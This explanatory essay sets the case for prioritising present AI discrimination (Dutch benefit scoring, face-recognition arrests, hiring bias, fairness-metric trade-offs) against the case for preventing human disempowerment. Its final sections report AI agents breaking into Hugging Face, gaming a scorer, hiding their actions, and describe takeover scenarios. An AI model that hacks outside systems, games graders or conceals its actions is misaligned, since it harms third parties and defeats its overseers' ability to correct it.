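# AI discrimination and AI disempowerment: the dispute over which concern comes first, and whether the two can be reconciled

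## The two concerns, the people who hold them, and how the dispute began

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which worry should come first. Some study the harm that AI systems do to people now, especially when a system that screens job applicants or recognises faces treats one social group worse than another. Others study the prospect that AI systems become so capable that humans lose control of their own future. The two groups dispute which problem should get the research effort, the money and the new laws, and whether attention to one takes away from the other. The argument was under way by 2016 and became a public quarrel in 2023. In September 2026, a resignation at one of the leading AI companies revived it before an audience of tens of millions.

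### The dispute in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and can build its own successors. Coxon wrote that people inside the industry believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. This rules out the suspicion that he was talking up the company's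 value, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

He wanted coordination between the laboratories and, if coordination required them, costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

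The warning followed two disclosures that summer. In July, according to Nairametrics, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them access to the internet. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive cited the Hugging Face incident in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI. He also argued that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one at Hugging Face, but more capable, might within six to twelve months be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of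 hijacked computers.

In an essay, Dario Amodei proposed three steps, none of which involved halting model training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. President Trump did not endorse it, and wrote in a post reproduced in The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

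Other critics thought the conversation was about the wrong thing. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that if governments regulate around a future fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies" and neglect the technology already in use. The linguist Emily Bender complained that journalists listened credulously to people from the industry, whether they were selling AI or dreading it, and treated everyone else as sceptics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she argued that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and of rivalry between states draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the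 concentration of corporate power. She had also said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent partly to escape liability under existing law.

Coxon and Gebru agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since neither trusts AI companies to police themselves. They disagree about what the systems are like. Coxon expects machines that can hack anything and acquire real power, while Gebru sees faulty, unreliable products with inflated reputations. Both descriptions can fit the same system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were faulty because they went after targets nobody had given them, and their skill at attacking those targets made them dangerous.

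### What the terms mean

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes people in a social group to be treated worse or to have worse outcomes, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose an employer trains a program on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and most of the people hired were men. The program may learn to mark down an application that mentions a women's college, although no one told it to consider sex. The definition covers outcomes as well as treatment because a program can apply one rule to everybody and still turn away far more people from one group, if the rule depends on something that the group has less of for reasons unrelated to the job.

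Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. It could happen suddenly, if AI systems seized control of weapons, money or infrastructure. It could also happen gradually, if firms and governments handed over so much work and so many decisions to AI that human choices had little effect. Existential risk is the broader risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that could kill everyone is an existential risk, whether or not AI is involved. Permanent disempowerment would also qualify, even if everyone survived and lived comfortably.

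Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions that the American network NPR produced in September 2026, defines it as the science of making AI systems behave in line with human values and safety rules. Both definitions leave open whose values count. A job-screening program that discriminates exactly as a prejudiced employer wants is well aligned with that employer. Much of the dispute depends on that question, because researchers who fear loss of control mostly picture a machine doing what nobody wants, while those who study discrimination mostly picture a machine doing what somebody powerful wants, or at least does not mind.

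AI ethics researchers give priority to discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms of deployed systems, while AI safety researchers give priority to catastrophic failure, loss of control and extinction. Both are loose groups with plenty of internal disagreement. They differ in emphasis, and a researcher in either group may also take the other's concerns seriously.

### Why the usual labels mislead

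The common labels of "near-term" for discrimination and "long-term" for disempowerment no longer fit, if they ever did. Coxon fears disempowerment within about four years, and the botnet Amodei describes could arrive within one. Discrimination can also do long-term harm. A wrongful arrest continues to affect the person arrested, and there is no reason to think that discrimination will go away by itself as models improve.

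"Real" and "hypothetical" describe the two concerns a little better, since discrimination has identifiable victims and no AI system has disempowered humanity. But the incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped the limits their makers had set on a small scale, fall somewhere in between. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. A permanent loss of human control is still a forecast that people can reasonably dispute, though forecasters can now start from something that has happened.

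The word "safety" causes the most confusion. Discrimination is a matter of safety to someone whom a face-recognition system has wrongly matched to a suspect, and the AI ethics literature has used the word that way too. Time summarizes the best-known paper that Gebru co-wrote as an argument that bias in language models resulted from a choice to put speed before safety. Huamani reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, under pressure from people who feared extinction, promised to "prioritize safety over speed", which is nearly the same wording for a quite different danger. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* treats this vocabulary as part of the contest: one faction describes AI's dangers as a matter of safety, while others prefer to talk of ethics, security or economics, so the choice of word often shows which faction is speaking. "Ethics" is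 no more exact than "safety", since the possible death of everyone is also an ethical question.

The labels also lead people to assume that each camp holds a fixed set of opinions, a stereotype that Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. In the stereotype, an AI ethics researcher cares about inequality and the mistreatment of workers, thinks AI is overhyped, and rejects effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has funded much AI safety research. An AI safety researcher supposedly believes the reverse on every point. Bristow and colleagues call the opposition a false binary between two overlapping communities, and they advise individuals on how to keep it from turning into an us-against-them conflict.

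The NPR guide supports them, partly by accident. It describes at least six factions: AI ethicists, "safetyists", effective altruists, a populist right, accelerationists with their allies on the tech right, and people who regard AI as a "normal technology" and reject both utopian and dystopian stories. Even these categories overlap. The guide says that effective altruists mostly fund work on AI risk while safetyists do the work, but it names Eliezer Yudkowsky as a leading effective altruist, and he co-founded a research institute devoted to making advanced AI safe. Its list of AI ethicists' worries includes autonomous weapons and the concentration of power among technology companies, which many AI safety researchers would also list. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist who has long attacked corporate power, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He made his case that month alongside Steve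 Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, though Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI.

A person's opinion on existential risk from AI is not a safe guide to their opinion on discrimination. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agreed with many critics of the big technology companies that the case for existential risk was unscientific, and that the rules its believers wanted could create a cartel of government-approved AI firms. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, he also linked the new worries about bias in AI to older fights over what social media companies should take down. He concluded that the public should refuse to let a "niche morality" govern AI. So a person can dismiss extinction and also have no wish to do anything about discrimination, or can take both seriously. The two beliefs are independent, and there are people who hold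 each of the four combinations.

### From the papers of 2016 to the letters of 2023

Two publications from 2016 illustrate the two concerns. In June six researchers, including Amodei, who was then at Google, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper asked colleagues to work on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and named five problems to start on. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it is rewarded only for clean floors (a harmful side effect), or cover up a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted). The other problems were how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training. The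 paper is mild by later standards. It argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and it listed fairness and privacy as related problems that also deserved work.

In October of that year Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, and the law professor Ryan Calo published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. They wrote that autonomous systems were already in use in hospitals and courtrooms, that there was no agreed way to assess the systems' effects on people, and that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from that task. They called for what they termed social-systems analysis, which would use law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines to study an AI system's effects on everyone it affects, at every stage from design to regulation. *Nature* had thus published the distraction claim, that talk of existential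 risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms, more than six years before the letters that made it famous.

Two conferences met for the first time in February 2018. The one in New York, later named FAccT, covered fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and became the main meeting place for research on algorithmic discrimination. The other, AIES, met in New Orleans and covered the wider subject of AI, ethics and society. Bristow and colleagues later presented their case against the binary at AIES.

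The next landmark was the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and what happened to one of its authors. The paper concerned large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. In a passage that Rolling Stone India quotes, it argued that text gathered from the web over-represents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, and that models trained on that text can amplify those views. It asked developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before building ever larger models, to select and document their training data carefully, and to work out in advance whether a planned system served the people it would affect.

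Gebru was then co-leading Google's ethical-AI team. In late 2020, Time reports, she refused a demand to take her name off the paper, and her job ended. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The affair started a wide argument about whether scientists at technology companies can publish work that criticises their employers' products. The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021, and Gebru later founded DAIR, an independent research institute.

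OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Bristow and colleagues. The letter's other requests drew much less notice. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Whether or not there was a pause, governments were also to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, require watermarks that help people tell synthetic content from real, and settle who is liable for harm. Amodei, who also feared loss of control, wrote in 2026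 that a pause had made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were so weak that researchers could not learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors objected in a reply dated March 31, writing that the harms of AI are already present and result from the acts of people and companies, whereas the letter had imagined powerful digital minds. They asked for regulation that enforces transparency by making companies disclose what data they train on and how they build their models, and by ensuring that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media. They also wanted companies held accountable for what their products do and workers protected from exploitation. Bristow and colleagues count this kind of criticism among the most deeply felt that the letter received, and note that it came from people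 who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society. Still, the reply endorsed some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center kept the statement short and asked for no particular law, pause or research programme so that people who agreed on little else could sign it. Critics responded by pointing to specific harms. An essay in Scientific American said the real threat from AI was routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, along with wrongful arrests and wage theft by software that manages workers.

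In a June 27 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of extinction suited technology companies, hindered the regulation of existing harms, and let a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They wanted governments to apply existing laws and write new ones where needed. They also wanted companies to test their systems rigorously before release and give the results to independent regulators, much as drug makers must submit clinical trial data. Most of those who had signed the March letter could have endorsed that last request, though not the headline.

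## Why some researchers put discrimination first

Researchers who put discrimination first largely base their case on how it arises. Identifiable people make a series of ordinary choices about data, targets and cut-off points, and the resulting system treats one group worse than another. So the harm can be traced, and somebody could stop it at several points.

### How a system comes to discriminate

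In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a model to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefit, a subsidy for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority built the model from its own records by comparing past applications that had proved correct with others that had not. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score. If officials had been stricter with some families than with others, the model learned that pattern along with any real signs of error.

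The agency wants to predict fraud, but its files show only what officials found and how they classified it, and a forgotten signature may be classified the same way as a forged invoice. *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a survey of such systems by Amnesty International, which wants many of them banned, gives a similar example of tools that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, even though arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

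The best-known example of a bad stand-in is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted each patient's medical costs instead of how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software's maker worked with the researchers on a better target.

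Training then adjusts the model to make as few errors as possible overall, which doesn't ensure accuracy for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the records, and the model is wrong about 30% of its members but only 5% of everyone else. The total error rate is 6.25%, and a developer who checks only the total will see little sign of a problem. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru broke down the error rates by skin tone and sex for three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A follow-up the next year found that all three companies had released versions with far fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

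A trained model usually outputs a score, and someone still has to decide how high a score triggers an investigation. With a lower threshold, investigators catch more fraud but also accuse more innocent people. How much harm an accusation does depends on the setting. In the Dutch case, a high score stopped the family's payments at once. The official who reviewed the file could not see why it had scored highly, and the authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its detection methods. The same score would have done much less damage if officials had responded with a helpful phone call.

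The findings then go back into the records. If two groups of equal size cheat equally often, and an agency aims nine in ten of its checks at one of them, about nine-tenths of the fraud it discovers will come from that group. If the agency then retrains its model on those discoveries, the group will look riskier than before, although nobody in it has changed their behaviour. The Dutch model was vulnerable to this feedback loop because it updated itself from experience.

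### Why one flag cannot be fair in every sense

Developers try to catch such problems with fairness metrics, which compare a system's results across groups. Several reasonable metrics exist, but they conflict. Suppose the agency's software covers two groups of 1,000 claimants each, with true fraud rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, it catches 80% of the fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty.

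| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who commit fraud | 100 | 200 |
| Guilty people flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Innocent people flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Share of all claimants flagged | 16% | 32% |

The agency can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, even though it flags innocent people in group B at more than twice the rate of innocent people in group A.

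Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is no accident of the numbers. Write p for the true rate of fraud in a group, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, FNR (false negative rate) for the share of guilty people the software misses, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of innocent people it flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

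The formula follows from counting. The software flags a share 1 − FNR of the guilty people in a group. For each guilty person flagged, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV innocent people, which here is one. Dividing the number of innocent people flagged by the number of innocent people in the group gives the false positive rate, and this step brings in p/(1 − p), the ratio of guilty to innocent people. The rate is 1/9 × 1 × 0.8, or 8.9%, for group A and 1/4 × 1 × 0.8, or 20%, for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the ratio of guilty to innocent people can differ, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the underlying rates do.

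Tuning the software replaces one inequality with another. The agency could demand more evidence against people in group B until it flagged only 8.9% of the innocent people there, or about 71. If half its flags were still correct, it would catch 71 of the group's 200 fraudsters, or 36%, compared with 80% in group A. If better software still caught 160 of them, 69% of flags in group B would be correct, compared with only 50% in group A. The agency could avoid these inequalities only if both groups had the same underlying fraud rate or the software never flagged an innocent person, and it cannot count on either.

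Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an American defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data, from one county in Florida, reoffended within two years. With that difference, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

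She also worked out that when a high score brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent members of the two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag stops someone's benefits for six months, an innocent person in group B loses 1.2 months of benefits on average, and one in group A loses about half a month.

The agency still has to consider fairness, because it has to decide who will bear its mistakes, and that is not a purely mathematical question. Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept. The proof also assumes the underlying rates are known, but in practice an agency estimates them from its own records, so a measured rate of 20% may partly reflect how hard its inspectors looked.

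### The Dutch benefits cases

The childcare model was part of a much larger scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, the authority stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

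The model gave an application points for several dozen risk factors, including the applicant not being a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that a yes-or-no question about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, an argument that is hard to follow. Officials also searched by nationality themselves. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

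The rules were hardest on the poor. The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, so poorer parents had received more and owed more when the authority demanded the money back. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments.

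The number of victims is still disputed. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), states that by the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of those parents were not really victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the ministry did not explicitly deny this and said it could not tell without reassessing every file.

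If NRC is right, up to about 24,000 victims remain, and nobody knows how many of them the model harmed. The authority had been stopping benefits for nine years before the model existed. Amnesty International, which could have gained from exaggerating the model's role, describes it as a small but important part of the affair. People who cite the scandal as a case of an algorithm harming tens of thousands of families are claiming too much.

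A second Dutch case is less famous but provides clearer evidence. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants scored more than 350,000 students on the risk that they were receiving money they were not entitled to. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the scoring used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, but no information about their origin. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. Students with a non-European migration background more often had these characteristics, so the agency singled them out more often.

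Nobody noticed the discrimination for over ten years. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The algorithm used a few fixed rules and no machine learning, so some people would not call it AI. But it shows that removing race or nationality from the inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other facts about a person can indicate them.

### Arrests after face recognition

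Police use face recognition to search a database for the faces that most closely match an image of a suspect. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through such software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed him at work at the time of the sale. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the authorities held him for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 based on bad matches.

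Detectives had shown Richardson's photograph to two witnesses, but this was not an independent check on the software's match. The ACLU explains why in a lawsuit on behalf of another man whom the same office's software had matched. The software searches for faces that resemble the culprit's, so even a wrong match will look like him. The police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the match rather than the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face will therefore tend to pick the person the software matched.

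Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. Nobody from the police department contacted her before marshals arrested her at gunpoint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Detectives did not meet her and her lawyer until five months later, when her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

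Facial recognition has become much more accurate since *Gender Shades*, but wrongful arrests have continued. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* argues that the main fault in the Jacksonville cases is the lack of safeguards. In one case, the software may have made no mistake. A sex offender had put another man's Facebook photographs on a dating app, the software led police to the man in the photographs, and they arrested him.

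Most of the early cases that became public involved Black people, which fits the uneven error rates of that period. Still, police can jail an innocent person without discriminating. Fifteen known cases are too few to show who is most at risk, especially since cases become known only when someone finds a lawyer or a reporter.

### Language models that screen job applicants

The evidence has changed most in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs across about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

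The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points by which employers favoured white names in a field experiment at 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

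This is hard to reconcile with the view that models simply reproduce the prejudices in their training text. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later alignment training first overcorrected and then improved. They did not test that explanation, however, and they had only one model from before 2024. They regard a preference for Black or female applicants as a failure of equal treatment too.

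*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found contrary evidence in six models that anyone can download. When the job advertisement used assertive, stereotypically masculine language, models playing the recruiter gave women lower scores, and warmer wording partly undid the penalty. Coded exclusionary language did much more harm to non-white candidates. The effect was between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups' scores and 1 means no overlap. An explicit statement of the candidate's race or sex caused most of the bias.

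The two studies are compatible, because Gao and colleagues supplied only names and never varied their instructions. A model may well treat candidates named Emily and Lakisha alike, yet give a lower rating to a candidate whose file states their race if the job advertisement hints that people of that race are unwelcome. An employer that finds no bias in one test therefore can't assume the model will be unbiased under other conditions.

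Both studies also asked models to pretend to be recruiters. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how deployed public systems behave in the organisations that use them. Court cases may produce some evidence on private-sector systems. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, use that software.

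### The argument for priority

Cases like these support the first part of the argument, that the harm is certain. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the extinction statement of May 2023. They hold that the first concern should be preventing the kinds of suffering that existing or soon-to-exist technology is known to make possible, and they consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They would let research on that risk continue, but not as a global priority. Their list of present harms also includes surveillance, manipulation and damage to workers, so discrimination is only part of what they would put first.

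Counts of known victims of AI discrimination are too low, and software repeats a mistake wherever people install it. This is part of the answer to the objection that the harm may be certain but is small, since fifteen known arrests and some tens of thousands of Dutch families do not compare with the loss of everyone's future. A gap of two percentage points in a widely used screening model means the disfavoured group loses 20,000 interviews in every million applications, whereas a prejudiced manager affects one office. According to Amnesty International, France's family benefits agency scores recipients for risk, and 32 million people live in households that receive its payments. Low income, unemployment and working while disabled all raise the score.

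Such a sum will never equal extinction, but the argument does not need it to. It can rest on the difference in probability, or on the claim that discrimination is a wrong as well as a loss, which raises the question of how to weigh rights against expected value. A flood that destroys a family's house causes a loss, but an official who drives them out of it because of a suspicion based on their nationality also wrongs them, and they have a complaint against somebody. Amnesty International makes this kind of objection to risk profiling, arguing that it punishes people for belonging to a group. The 160 innocent people in group B come under suspicion because of what others who resemble them have done, and they could object even if the investigation caused them no loss.

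The people harmed also tend to be the least able to fight back. Dutch parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Lipps left jail in a North Dakota winter with no coat and no money to get home, and later lost her house. People with savings and a lawyer can often get a mistake corrected in weeks, which is one reason to think politicians will hear about these harms late.

Some researchers also argue that we know who is responsible for the harm and how to remedy it. Those responsible are easier to identify than those who would be responsible for a future catastrophe, although it took years of work by journalists, auditors and lawyers, and blame can still be divided among the vendor, the agency and the official who trusted the score. The remedies are known in outline. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 American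 organisations, asked a congressional commission for mandatory bias testing, strong enforcement, and a law that makes unjustified unequal outcomes illegal even without intent. Detroit agreed in 2024, after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, that officers must have independent evidence before they use a face match to seek a warrant.

AI ethics researchers disagree, however, about whether to repair such systems or abolish them. The research organisation TNO helped write a Dutch guideline for public bodies that want to profile people fairly, which it presents in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). Amsterdam had already spent years trying to build a fair model to detect welfare fraud, testing it for bias and revising it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), some bias remained in the live pilot, including against women,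 and the city abandoned the model.

Sennay Ghebreab, who helped lead an inquiry into profiling for a Dutch state commission on discrimination, wants the government to stop profiling. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that random checks work at least as well. In the example above, they would work worse. The software flags 480 people and catches 240 fraudsters, while 480 random checks would catch about 72 and would affect 408 innocent people instead of 240. Random checks would affect the same share of innocent people in both groups, but that share would be 24%, which is higher than either group's under the software. So Ghebreab's claim can be right only if real profiling is much less accurate than this invented software. That may be true, since Ghebreab points out that nobody has convincingly shown government profiling to be effective.

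If remedies for discrimination exist, institutions may apply them even without giving the problem special priority, and two European cases support this view. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the system's legal basis did not sufficiently protect privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites a United Nations expert who called this one of the first such rulings anywhere. Sweden's social insurance agency shut down a system that disproportionately flagged women, low earners and people with foreign-born parents, after journalists exposed it and the data protection authority began to investigate.

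But correction has been slow and has seldom started inside the institution at fault. The Swedish system had run since at least 2013, and the French one dates from 2010 and is still before the courts. Jacksonville's sheriff had said publicly, after an earlier wrongful arrest, that a face match alone was not enough, but Richardson was still jailed. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority, quoted in NL Times' *Privacy watchdog urges Dutch government to regulate AI quickly*, complains that the government has been slow to act on the lessons of the childcare affair. Ghebreab says Dutch agencies have been profiling more. Institutions that did change course usually did so because reporters, campaigners and victims had already made discrimination their priority.

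## Why others put human disempowerment first

In the discrimination cases above, correction came after the harm, and it came because victims could still sue, reporters could publish and voters could punish a government. Researchers who put disempowerment first fear that it would also take away these means of correction. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not count, because a government that lets software plan its train timetables can still change the rules or switch the software off.

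A few people could also disempower everyone else by using obedient AI to rule without their cooperation. This is a third route to disempowerment, besides the sudden seizure of control by AI systems and the gradual handover already described.

### Takeover by a misaligned system

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in November, he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Under his definition, anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) includes the full lecture.

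Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the danger starts with the way companies train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries something, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If an agent can score higher by reward hacking, for instance by fooling the grader, training strengthens that too. A capable enough agent might score highest by gathering power and resources, undermining the people who could correct it, and hiding what it did.

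For now, people can usually correct such an agent. Christiano worries that AI will soon do AI research by itself, so that each improvement produces more and better automated researchers. He thinks the first six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A system with the flaw in its training would then be too capable for anyone to overrule.

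Better training methods could prevent this, and slower development could give researchers time to find them. Penalizing models for cheating has not been enough, because they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano wants developers to slow down where necessary, publish their evidence about the risk and agree on shared standards, and he wants governments to coordinate at home and abroad. He does not think the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

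### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is the best evidence so far that training can produce such behaviour. OpenAI was testing agents on 898 cybersecurity problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even when a problem seemed impossible, and some tried riskier things the longer they reasoned. Agents that were supposed to work alone set up a shared message board, where 93% of the problems they discussed were among those 198.

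OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that 1,200 agents had used the board to send 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They also found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Most press coverage had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were the attackers.

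This effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. They had broken into another company because they misjudged their situation.

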